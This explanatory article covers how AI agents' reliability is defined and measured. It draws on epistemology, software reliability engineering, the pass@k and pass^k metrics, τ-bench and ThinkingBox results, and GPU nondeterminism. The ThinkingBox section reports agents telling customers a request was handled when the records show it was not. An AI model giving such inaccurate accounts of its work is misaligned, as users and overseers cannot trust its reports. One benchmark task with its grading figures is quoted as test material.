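# Whether AI agents can give correct answers consistently, and how to measure it

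## A correct answer and a reliable way of producing correct answers

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal in several steps, using tools and reading their results. Companies use agents to answer customers, edit code and manage databases. An agent's reliability is the rate at which it gets correct results over a stated range of tasks, conditions and attempts. Research on reliability draws on epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and belief, and on reliability engineering, in which engineers estimate how often machines and programs will fail in use.

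Suppose an online shop has an agent that decides refund requests. A customer writes that a lamp arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop refunds damaged goods within thirty days of delivery, and the lamp came twelve days ago, so the correct result is approval. The request, the policy that governs it and the correct result together make up a task. The agent looks up the order, reads the policy, compares the dates, and issues or declines the refund. Every step relies on the agent's scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A run is one complete attempt, from the customer's message to the decision, and its trajectory is the record of everything the agent wrote, did and read along the way.

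The shop's engineers now give the agent the same request five times. It approves the request in three runs and declines it in the other two, because in those it counts the thirty days from the date of the order, which was five weeks ago. The engineers could also vary the circumstances without changing the task. For example, the customer might word the complaint differently, the order database might return its dates in another format, or the payment tool might fail on the first try. A condition is any such circumstance that can differ between runs.

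Someone who watched only the first run would have seen a correct answer but learned little about the agent. The per-task success rate is the probability that a run of this task under these conditions succeeds. It describes the process that produces the answers, and it can't be determined from a single run. Three successes in five runs suggest a rate of around 60%, though the true rate could be much higher or lower. Even an exact rate would apply only to this request about one lamp.

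### From the stopped clock to process reliabilism

Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock, from *Human Knowledge* (1948), shows the same gap in a human believer. In Cambridge Blog's retelling, someone walks past a clock, reads 9:12 and comes to believe that it is 9:12. The time is indeed 9:12, but the clock had stopped earlier at that position. Hardly anyone would call this true belief knowledge, because the same glance ten minutes later would have produced a false one.

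If truth is not enough, how a belief was formed must matter. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, developed this idea into a theory, and a number of epistemologists later came to see the paper as a turning point in their field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*. Goldman began with bad ways of forming beliefs, such as confused reasoning, wishful thinking, emotional attachment, guesswork and hasty generalisation, all of which produce errors a large part of the time. Perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection mostly produce true beliefs. Goldman therefore proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, meaning the tendency of that process to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Under this view, called process reliabilism, justification comes in degrees. A person who sees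 a mountain goat clearly from thirty yards has a better justified belief about it than one who glimpses it from far off, because distant glimpses mislead more often.

The theory is about beliefs, but we can apply it to an agent without assuming that the agent has any, because Goldman defines a process broadly, as an operation that turns inputs into outputs. He took a process to be a type, something that can occur repeatedly, because "only types have statistical properties such as producing truth 80% of the time". A single run of the refund agent has no success rate, just as a single coin toss has no frequency of heads.

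The theory also allows a process that sometimes errs to justify the beliefs it produces, so some justified beliefs are false. Neither one wrong refusal nor one correct approval proves whether the shop's agent is reliable.

Goldman also saw that some processes, such as reasoning, will often produce falsehoods from false inputs even when nothing is wrong with the process. He therefore introduced the idea of conditional reliability. A process is conditionally reliable if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. Suppose the shop's database holds the wrong delivery date for the lamp, and the agent reasons correctly from that date and declines. The decision is wrong, but the fault lies in the data, so engineers who want to repair the system need to count this failure separately from the two runs in which the agent misapplied the policy.

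One objection to the theory concerns the conditions under which a process must be reliable. Goldman imagined a world in which a benevolent demon arranges matters so that wishful thinking usually comes true. Wishful thinking is reliable there, yet it seems odd to say that it justifies any belief. He was unsure how to answer. One could accept the odd result, judge a process only by how it performs in surroundings that nobody has manipulated, or judge it by how it performs in the actual world. The second and third answers specify the circumstances in which the process has to succeed, as an engineer would naturally do. An agent that does well only on test requests someone has tidied up in advance is in much the same position as the wishful thinker, because its success depends on circumstances arranged for it.

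### The generality problem

It is also hard to say whether the glance at the stopped clock at 9:12 was a reliable way to learn the time, because the glance can be described in two ways. It was an instance of reading a wall clock, which is reliable, and of reading this particular clock on the day after it stopped, which is very unreliable.

Goldman had noticed that the choice of type affects the verdict. A type defined narrowly enough has only one instance, so it is either completely reliable or completely unreliable. People ordinarily seem to think in broad types, but he could not say exactly which. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) argues that this problem defeats the theory. In its example, Smith, who knows her trees, looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple. Her belief that there is a maple near the house is justified if any belief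 is. But the single sequence of events in her eyes and brain belongs to several types. It is an instance of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and of recognising a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable. Since a window pane is a solid object, it is also an instance of identifying a tree's species behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable. A reliabilist has to explain which of these types must be reliable for Smith's belief to be justified.

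In a simpler version, the types are nested. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, a PhilPapers summary of the debate, gives the example of the belief that one is looking at a computer. The process that produces this belief can be described as visual perception, as visual perception under favourable conditions, or as visual perception under favourable conditions at this very place and time. The belief is moderately justified on the broadest description and impeccably justified on the narrowest.

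The same is true of the refund agent. Its first run can be described as answering a customer's message, deciding a refund request, or deciding a refund request in which the order date and the delivery date fall on different sides of the thirty-day limit. Suppose the agent gets 94% of all messages right, 85% of refund requests, and 60% of refund requests with dates on different sides of the limit. Each figure accurately describes a process that includes that run. Calling the agent "94% reliable" is therefore indefinite unless the tasks and conditions are also stated, because the figure changes with them.

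Philosophers have proposed several solutions, and Conee and Feldman set three requirements for any of them. A solution must rest on a principle rather than case-by-case choices, it must sort beliefs plausibly into justified and unjustified, and it must make justification depend on reliability. They compare a solution that fails the first requirement to a theory that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, where the theorist decides which type is suitable after seeing which horse won.

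People commonly sort ways of forming beliefs into types such as careful perception or a hasty look, but one belief falls under many of these types, and the types are too coarse. For example, a quick glance is enough to justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has.

William Alston looked to psychology instead, and held that only one input-output function is really at work when a person forms a belief. Conee and Feldman reply that when a pot of water boils on the stove at sea level, the event is the boiling of water at that pressure, the boiling of water, and the boiling of a liquid. All three descriptions are physically real, and physics gives no reason to prefer one. Choosing the most specific type available is worse, they argue. Their example is Jones, who identifies elms by counting the notches on a leaf and dividing by a magic number.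 If those notches occur only on elms, his highly specific process never errs, and the theory has to rate his numerology as highly as an expert's judgement.

Mark Heller proposed that context settles which type of process is meant, since people use the word "reliable" every day without confusion. Conee and Feldman grant that this sometimes works. If Jones says he can start his old car by rolling it downhill, by jump-starting it, or by praying and turning the key, and then calls the way he has just started it reliable, everyone knows which type he means. But Conee and Feldman deny that people usually give such a list when they talk about knowledge. A person who says that Smith knows there is a maple outside may have no process in mind, or the wrong one.

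Bishop argues that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the generality problem, so the problem cannot count against reliabilism in particular. In *The specificity of the generality problem*, Conee (2013) replies that it is specific to process reliabilism and theories much like it. There is no agreed solution. Juan Comesaña tried to define the relevant type of process by the evidence on which a person bases a belief, borrowing from Conee and Feldman's rival theory. In *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, Matheson (2015) argues that this approach also fails and leads reliabilism to new wrong verdicts.

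### Reliability under given conditions

The old car is probably the most useful example in this dispute for measuring agents. Conee and Feldman object to Heller that context seldom supplies a list of types. An engineer can write the list, because the goal is to know how often a system will fail in a particular use, and that use determines which type to measure. Epistemologists, by contrast, want the facts themselves to pick out one type for every belief.

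The standard definitions of reliability include this step, so reliability cannot be measured under them without specifying the environment. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it in the entry *reliability* (2015) as the "ability to perform as required, without failure", over a given interval and under given conditions. A note adds that the conditions include the mode of operation, stress levels, the environment and maintenance. *Introduction*, Lyu's opening chapter in a 1996 handbook of software reliability engineering, defines software reliability as the probability that software operates without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. The time may also be expressed as a number of program runs.

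Anyone measuring reliability must also say what counts as part of the system. Lyu describes a military computer system that had to run for 100 hours on average between failures. Engineers who considered only the hardware predicted 125.9 hours. Once they included software failures in two of its subsystems, the prediction fell to 11.9 minutes of processor time. Goldman faced the same question about people and decided, with some hesitation, to count only processes inside the nervous system. By that standard, the man who read the stopped clock did nothing wrong, and whatever keeps him from knowledge lies outside his head. A shop has to count the whole system, because its customers deal with the model, the scaffold, the database and the payment tool together. A figure for the model alone could mislead the shop as badly as the hardware figure misled the engineers.

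John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories and one of the founders of software reliability engineering, used an operational profile to decide how much each condition should count. The profile lists the things a system will have to do and the probability that each will come up. Because no one can test every combination of inputs to a sizable program, Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, advise testers to choose cases in proportion to expected use and then apply statistics to the failures. Testers can then state, for instance, that at a stated level of confidence, the probability of 1,000 processor hours without failure under the expected pattern of use is at least 0.995.

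In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa gives the example of a telephone service that forwards its subscribers' calls and faxes to whatever numbers they have entered. Of the 500 test cases, 85 (17%) tested the processing of fax calls. The testers chose these cases with equal probability from classes of input that the program handles differently, such as faxes forwarded to a number in the local calling area.

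The profile can change a reliability figure a good deal while the system stays exactly as it is. Let the shop's agent succeed in 98% of runs on questions about deliveries, 95% on changes of address and 60% on refunds. In a shop where these make up 70%, 20% and 10% of requests, one multiplies each success rate by its share and adds the results:

0.70 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.936

In a second shop, which sells fragile goods, the shares are 20%, 20% and 60%, and the same sum gives 0.746. Both figures are correct, but each depends on the agent's work as well as on the agent. Lyu notes that software can lose reliability when its use changes abruptly, even though it does not wear out as hardware does.

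Musa's method needs two changes to fit agents. Musa and Ackerman treat the inputs as the source of randomness, because nobody knows which request will come next, but a program that has failed on a given input will generally fail on it again until someone fixes the fault. The refund agent adds a second source of randomness, since the same request succeeds in one run and fails in the next. Each entry in the profile therefore needs repeated runs. The profile also has to cover conditions, such as how customers phrase things, which date formats the database returns, and how often the payment tool times out.

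Usage rates are harder to estimate for an agent than for a telephone service with a fixed menu, because customers can type anything. Musa thought this difficulty was exaggerated. He argued that the business side of a company often has the data already, and that a profile with errors is far better than none. That seems right for common requests, but an average weighted by use gives little information about rare ones, some of which are expensive. Musa allowed for this by giving critical operations more tests than their frequency alone would justify. The shop must also choose its list of tasks before it sees the results, since otherwise it can get almost any reliability figure it likes, as Conee and Feldman's horse race warns.

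### Capability, consistency, robustness and reliability

People often call an agent "reliable" when they mean that it can do a task, or that it always does the same thing. Capability is what an agent can do in at least some runs. Consistency is how often repeated runs give the same result, whether right or wrong. Robustness is how well an agent keeps succeeding when conditions change, and reliability is the rate of correct results over the stated range. An agent at the refund desk could have some of these properties without the others.

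The agent that approves the lamp refund in three runs out of five can reach the correct answer but doesn't do so consistently. A second version always counts the thirty days from the order date, so it wrongly declines the refund in every run. An engineer can reproduce a consistent error like this and find its cause, but the customer with the broken lamp still doesn't get a refund. Comparing the agent's runs only with one another won't reveal the error, because they all agree.

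A third version approves in every run when the database gives the delivery date as "4 March 2026". When the same date appears as 03/04/2026, the agent reads it as 3 April, concludes that the lamp has not been delivered yet, and declines in every run. The agent is capable and is consistent under either condition, but it is not robust to changes in date format. Whether it is reliable depends on which formats the shop uses. If the shop's database always spells out the month, the agent may be reliable on every case it meets, but it may stop being reliable if a software update changes the format.

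An agent can also be robust without being consistent. Robustness compares an agent's performance under changed conditions with its own performance elsewhere, so an agent that succeeds in three runs of five is robust if that rate holds however the customer phrases the request or the date is formatted. An agent can likewise be reliable without being very capable, or capable without being reliable, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also holds. One that can only change delivery addresses, but does so correctly nearly every time, is reliable over a narrow range. A far more capable agent may handle any request in the shop but occasionally get each of them wrong.

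An agent that is almost always right is also consistent, because its results can rarely differ between runs. At lower success rates, an agent may or may not be consistent. Suppose two agents are both right in 80% of runs over the shop's whole range of requests. The first succeeds in four runs out of five on every task, while the second always succeeds on four fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest. The shop can learn which requests the second agent fails on and send those to a member of staff, but the first agent may fail any customer. Both agents have the same average over single runs, but they differ on measures such as pass^k, the probability that all of k runs of a task succeed.

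## Scoring repeated runs of the same task

Running an agent several times on each of many tasks gives a count of successes for every task. The refund agent, for example, succeeded in three of its five runs on the broken lamp task. Researchers combine these counts into a single score in several ways, and the same agent can look almost perfect on one score and almost useless on another.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

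Let p be an agent's success rate on one task, and assume that the runs are independent, so that the result of one run does not change the odds of the next. A single run then succeeds with probability p. All of k runs succeed with probability p multiplied by itself k times, or pᵏ. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging each of these probabilities over the tasks in a test gives the three standard scores:

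pass@1 = average of p

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = average of pᵏ

When k is 1, all three are equal. As k grows, pass@k rises because the agent has more chances to succeed, and pass^k falls because it has more chances to fail.

Researchers first used pass@k to score computer programs written by language models. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) counts a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests. A programmer with such tests can generate ten programs and keep one that passes, so a single success is enough. However, a customer service agent usually gets only one chance with each customer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k") in *τ-bench* (2024) for work that an agent has to get right every time.

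Suppose two agents both have a pass@1 of 60%. The steady agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the erratic agent has a 60% chance of success on every task. Over five runs, the steady agent's pass@5 and pass^5 are both 60%, because extra runs never change a result. The erratic agent's pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99.0%, and its pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. The erratic agent therefore scores much higher than the steady one on pass@5 but much lower on pass^5. Rabanser and colleagues describe the same contrast and judge the steady agent far more manageable.

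The average alone is therefore not enough to calculate pass^k. Using 0.6⁵ as the pass^5 for a 60% average assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. Pass^k is at least pass@1 raised to the power k and at most pass@1, so an agent with a 60% average can have a pass^5 anywhere from 7.8% to 60%. For k = 2, the exact value is the square of pass@1 plus the variance of p across tasks. That variance is 0.24 for the steady agent and 0 for the erratic one, so their pass^2 scores are 60% and 36%.

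### Estimating the scores from a limited number of runs

Engineers don't know p, so they estimate these scores from n runs of each task, of which c succeed. The simplest method is to replace p with the observed success rate c/n, which gives (c/n)ᵏ for pass^k. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate, and it is too high on average.

Suppose an agent succeeds on a task half the time, so pass^2, the probability that two runs both succeed, is 25%. Two runs will produce two successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time, and none a quarter of the time. The plug-in estimates of pass^2 are then 100%, 25% and 0%, respectively. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these estimates average 37.5%, which is higher than the true 25%.

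The bias arises because (c/n)ᵏ is the probability of drawing k successes from the recorded runs when one may draw the same run more than once, so a single lucky run can count twice. The remedy is to draw without putting anything back. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Of these sets, C(c, k) contain only successes, so the share of sets with no failure in them is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

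This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Each set of k runs has probability pᵏ of containing only successes, so the expected share of all-success sets is also pᵏ. The sets overlap, but this does not affect the expected value. In the example with two runs, the formula gives 100%, 0% and 0%, which average to the correct 25% when weighted by their probabilities.

The same reasoning applied to the n − c failures gives the probability that all k runs fail, and subtracting it from 1 gives the unbiased estimate of pass@k:

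1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Each score is the average of its per-task estimates. The lamp request succeeded in three of five runs, which form ten possible pairs. Three pairs contain only successes, and nine contain at least one success, so the estimates are 30% for pass^2 and 90% for pass@2. The plug-in method would give 36% and 84%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* notes that the plug-in method consistently underestimates pass@k.

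The unbiased estimate of pass^k is right on average, but it can be far off for a single task, and when k is close to n, the result of one run can change it greatly. If an agent succeeds in 8 out of 10 runs, only one of the 45 ways to choose eight runs avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. With seven successes it would be 0%, with nine 20%, and with ten 100%. The plug-in estimate for eight successes is 0.8^8, or 16.8%.

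If the agent's true success rate on the task is 80%, the correct answer is 16.8%. The plug-in method gives that answer when exactly eight of the ten runs succeed, but the number of successes varies from one batch of ten to the next. Over many batches, the plug-in estimates average 28.7%, because (c/n)ᵏ rises more after a lucky batch than it falls after an unlucky one. The unbiased estimates do average 16.8%, but individual estimates range from 0% to 100%, so they are nearly worthless for a single task and useful only when averaged over many.

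*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian framework as an alternative. A Bayesian estimate starts with a spread of plausible values for p and narrows it as results come in. In the simplest version, where every value of p is equally plausible at the start, ten successes in ten runs imply a 58% chance that the next eight will all succeed. The unbiased formula gives 100%, though ten runs are too few to justify that certainty. The drawback of the Bayesian method is that someone has to choose the starting spread, which can substantially affect the answer when there are few runs.

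### Outcome consistency, thresholds and ratios

pass^k mixes two questions, whether an agent's runs agree and whether they are right. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a separate score for agreement, which they call outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the observed share of successes on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds exactly half the time. The score equals twice the probability that two runs of the task agree, minus 1.

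An agent can therefore get a perfect score by failing every run. The version of the refund agent that declines the lamp refund every time scores 1 on that task, while the version that approves it in three runs out of five scores 0.04. An agent that succeeds in 20% of runs scores the same as one that succeeds in 80%. Outcome consistency is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of success such as pass@1.

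The score also depends on the number of runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and five runs cannot split evenly, so no task can score 0. Suppose an agent's result on every task is a coin flip, so the true score is 0. All five runs agree with probability 1/16, which scores 1. They split four to one with probability 5/16, which scores 0.36, and three to two with probability 10/16, which scores 0.04. The average is 0.2. With n runs, a coin-flip agent averages 1/n, so scores from five runs and twenty runs are not comparable. Multiplying the score by n, subtracting 1 and dividing by n − 1 removes this bias.

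Readers who compare published figures should also check which formula produced them. Princeton's *Methodology*, a web page about the same set of measures, gives an older formula that divides the variance of a task's results by p(1 − p). For any task with mixed results, that ratio exceeds 1 and the score falls to 0, so four successes in five runs count as no more consistent than three. Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for spotting a mistake in the calculation given in an earlier preprint.

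Another criticism of pass^k is that it is too strict, because one failure in sixteen runs counts as much as sixteen failures. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a chosen fraction of k runs succeed. It equals pass^k when the fraction is 1, and pass@k when the fraction is so small that one success is enough. The estimator again counts sets of k runs, but it includes every set with enough successes. Liu and colleagues also average G-Pass@k over all fractions above one half to get a single number.

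They tested the measure on language models that solved mathematics problems without tools, with 48 runs per problem and k set to 16. On their LiveMathBench problems, GPT-4o got 44.8% right when it always chose the most likely next word, and Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 got 41.6%. When at least half of 16 runs had to be right, the scores were 41.9% and 39.4%. When all 16 had to be right, GPT-4o fell to 22.2% and Mistral's model only to 32.9%, so which model ranks higher depends on how much failure is acceptable.

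*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) also divides pass^k by pass@1, for customer service agents working in English and five languages used in Southeast Asia. If a task is picked at random and run k times, this ratio is the probability that the other k − 1 runs succeed, given that the first one did. It is useful to someone who has just watched an agent succeed once and wants to know how likely it is to keep succeeding at the same task.

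The ratio ignores tasks that an agent never solves, so a weak agent can score well. When the whole test was translated from English, Qwen3-235B solved the fewest tasks of three models but had the highest ratio over three runs, at 0.63, compared with 0.62 for GPT-5-mini and 0.59 for Kimi-K2.5. These differences are small and three runs per task measure them only roughly, but they show that the ratio can't replace pass@1. The ratio compares runs within a single setting, so it is closer to a measure of consistency on the tasks an agent can do, although Nguyen and colleagues call it a measure of robustness.

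The table shows all these scores for the steady agent, the erratic agent and a mixed agent that succeeds in 90% of runs on half the tasks and in 30% on the other half. The scores use the true success rates, so they contain no estimation error.

| | Steady agent | Mixed agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 91.6% | 99.0% |
| At least 4 of 5 runs succeed | 60% | 47.5% | 33.7% |
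| pass^5 | 60% | 29.6% | 7.8% |
| pass^5 divided by pass@1 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

### τ-bench

Yao and colleagues, at the company Sierra, built τ-bench around two invented businesses, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each business has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a policy the agent must follow. A language model plays the customer, using written instructions the agent never sees.

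In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The run succeeds if the agent's only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues wrote the instructions so that each task has only one correct final state, which lets a program grade each run.

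The conversation leading to that state can vary, because the model that plays the customer words its messages differently between runs. To get a high pass^k in τ-bench, an agent must therefore handle some changes in wording as well as its own variability.

GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models Yao and colleagues tested, had a pass@1 of 61.2% on the shop tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks, where other researchers later found many faulty answer keys. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. Yao and colleagues concluded that agents of this kind were too inconsistent for real customer service. That is fair, but if all the shop tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only about 2% (0.612⁸). GPT-4o was much closer to the mixed agent than to the erratic one, because it solved some tasks nearly every time and seldom solved others.

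Yao and colleagues read 40 of GPT-4o's failed runs in the shop and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then fixed. In 55% of the remaining 36, the agent had entered a wrong detail in a tool or given the customer wrong information. In one case, it picked the wrong replacement for a lamp. In another 25% it made a wrong decision under the shop's policy, and in 19% it handled only part of the request. When the researchers removed the policy, the agent's pass@1 fell by 4.4 points in the shop and by 22.4 points at the airline, whose rules are harder to guess. Many of its successes in the shop apparently depended more on common sense than on the written rules.

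### ThinkingBox

Microsoft's ThinkingBox, described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), is a larger test of the same general kind. It has 507 tasks in five areas: retail, travel, car insurance, IT support inside a bank, and IT and personnel support inside a consulting firm. Li, Ko and colleagues tested 18 models with 20 runs per task, or 10,140 runs for each model. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the same records, so nothing an agent does in one run can affect the next.

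Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. An agent collects the booking reference, looks up the reservation and tells the guest it has added the request, but leaves the special requests field empty. ThinkingBox would mark this run as failed, because a program compares the final records with the expected ones and rejects missing, wrong or additional changes. In 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks the agent's last message for something the records can't show, such as a warning that the hotel does not guarantee a quiet room.

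Without such a check, the counts of successes would be badly wrong, because someone who read only the final messages would take many failed runs for successes. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 of the models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed some record and ended the conversation normally. In 67%, its last tool call had also returned no error.

The table gives results for 13 of the 18 models. The last column is the share of tasks a model solved in all 20 runs, which is also the unbiased estimate of pass^20.

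| Model | pass@1 | Solved at least once in 20 runs (pass@20) | Solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 8.7% |
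| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3% | 84.6% | 3.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 56.2% | 13.8% |
| o3-pro | 19.3% | 61.5% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 4.7% | 25.4% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are close to real examples of the steady and the erratic agent. Their averages differ by less than one percentage point, but GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks every time, 147 never, and 129 some of the time. Kimi-K3 solved 68 every time, 31 never, and 408 some of the time. A company that tried GPT-6 Astra on its own requests could learn fairly quickly which ones not to give it. A few trial runs would reveal much less about Kimi-K3, because its results vary from run to run on four out of five tasks.

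Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70 tasks in every one of 20 runs, slightly more than Kimi-K3's 68, even though its average is 25 points lower.

The averages also hide large differences between areas. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 82% of runs on retail tasks but 41% on the bank's IT support. Claude Opus 5 had the best overall average but succeeded in only 50% of runs on travel tasks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.4.

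Some published pass^20 scores for this benchmark disagree. Microsoft reports 25.25% for GPT-5.4 (128 of 507 tasks), while Li and colleagues report 30.62% from the same 128. Li's group used the plug-in formula because, they explain, the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes and so can't distinguish between models on hard tasks. With 20 runs and k set to 20, a task with 19 successes adds nothing to the unbiased score but counts as 36% of a success in the plug-in score. However, their figure for Claude Opus 5 is exactly its share of tasks with 20 successes, which suggests that it doesn't include this partial credit. For consistency, the table above uses that share for every model.

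Some of the failures may not be the agents' fault. Li and colleagues count a run as failed if a server error interrupts it. The simulated customer, played by GPT-5.4-mini, can also make mistakes. Two language models judged 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.3% as containing unsupported or contradictory claims, though two human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged replies they were shown. A small rate of outside faults barely affects pass@1 but lowers pass^20 much more. If such faults caused 1% of runs to fail, an otherwise perfect agent would have a pass@1 of 99% and a pass^20 of 82%.

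### Choosing k

The right score depends on how people will use the agent. If a thousand customers each make one refund request, the expected number of wrong decisions depends only on pass@1, provided the test uses the same mix of requests as the shop receives. The steady agent and the erratic agent would each get about 400 wrong. In this case, pass^k only helps show whether the shop could have predicted those failures.

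In other uses, k is the number of times the agent will actually do the task. If an agent prepares the same payroll every month, pass^12 gives the probability of a year without a mistake. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each payroll right has only a 54% chance of getting all twelve right. Pass@k is the right score when someone can easily recognise a correct result and discard the others without harm. Sun and Hansen (2026) leave pass@k out of *BC-Bench*, a test of agents that fix bugs in Microsoft's business software, arguing that engineers care whether an agent works when asked, rather than whether one of many retries does.

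When no such number is obvious, it helps to think of k as setting a pass mark for each task. A task's pass^5 is above 50% only if the agent's success rate on it is above 87%. The mark is 92% for pass^8 and 97% for pass^20, and a mark of 99% requires a k of 69. A pass^5 of 50% is therefore a much weaker result than a pass^20 of 50% on the same tasks.

A larger k also separates strong agents better. Liu and colleagues found that their models' results were consistent at k values of 4, 8 and 16, and that 16 distinguished best between advanced models. But a larger k needs more runs, which makes testing more expensive. In 2024, one run of a τ-bench shop task cost Yao and colleagues about $0.61, including the simulated customer, so eight runs of all 115 tasks would have cost roughly $560.

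Sun and Hansen ran each of their 101 tasks five times, after preliminary experiments with ten runs on a smaller set. They report pass^5, so k equals n and the score is the share of tasks that the agent solved in all five runs. This is easy to understand, but it treats a task with four successes the same as one with none. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold and GPT-5.2-Codex in GitHub Copilot both had a pass^5 of 49.5%, although their average success rates were 68.5% and 60.8%. The two were tested on slightly different versions of the benchmark, so the comparison is approximate.

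Running each task more than k times, as Liu and colleagues did with 48 runs for a k of 16, gives steadier estimates and lets researchers plot pass^k for every k up to the number of runs. Publishing the number of successes on each task is even more useful, because anyone can then calculate the score they need with the estimator they prefer.

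## Why runs of the same task differ

The refund agent approved a refund for the cracked lamp in three runs and declined it in two, although the customer's message, the policy and the order record were the same every time. Some of this variation comes from the language model, because software picks each word partly at random and the computer's rounding errors vary between runs. Some comes from the tools, websites and people that the agent deals with. Most of these differences are tiny at first, but in an agent they can grow into opposite decisions.

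### Random sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the refund agent is about to write which date it will check, and the model gives "delivery" a probability of 60% and "order" 40%. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities don't change. At 0.5, the probability of "delivery" becomes 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%, and at 0.2 it is 88%. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

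When a model samples its tokens, two long runs will almost never match word for word. If the model assigns 99% probability to one token and 1% to another at each of 1,000 positions, the chance that two runs match throughout is about two in a billion.

Lowering the temperature makes an agent's actions more uniform, but not always identical. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested agents on questions that required combining facts from several passages, which the agents could find and read with tools. In a small test with 20 questions and five runs of each, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero reduced the average number of different action sequences per question from 1.7 to 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1.6 to 1.4 for GPT-5, and from 3.3 to 2.3 for Llama 3.1 70B. The share of correct answers changed by no more than two percentage points for any model.

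### Why temperature zero does not give identical output

Even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, the same request often produces different text because of how computers add numbers. They store most values to a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250. This rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

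A model's probabilities come from a huge number of such additions, which graphics processors (GPUs) split into parts and carry out in parallel. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He shows that a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time. Differences between runs are therefore mostly not explained by the parts finishing in an unpredictable order and changing the rounding, as many engineers had assumed.

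The more important cause is that a server handles several requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. That size depends on how many people are using the server at the time, which no single user can see or control. If exactly the same set of requests arrived again, the server would give identical answers.

These rounding differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

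*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that server load can change a model's output, using two small models on the team's own GPU. The team sent each of several medical prompts 20 times at temperature zero. When the server handled one request at a time, each of the twelve combinations of model, prompt and settings produced the same text all 20 times. When the server was also handling other requests, four of the twelve produced more than one text.

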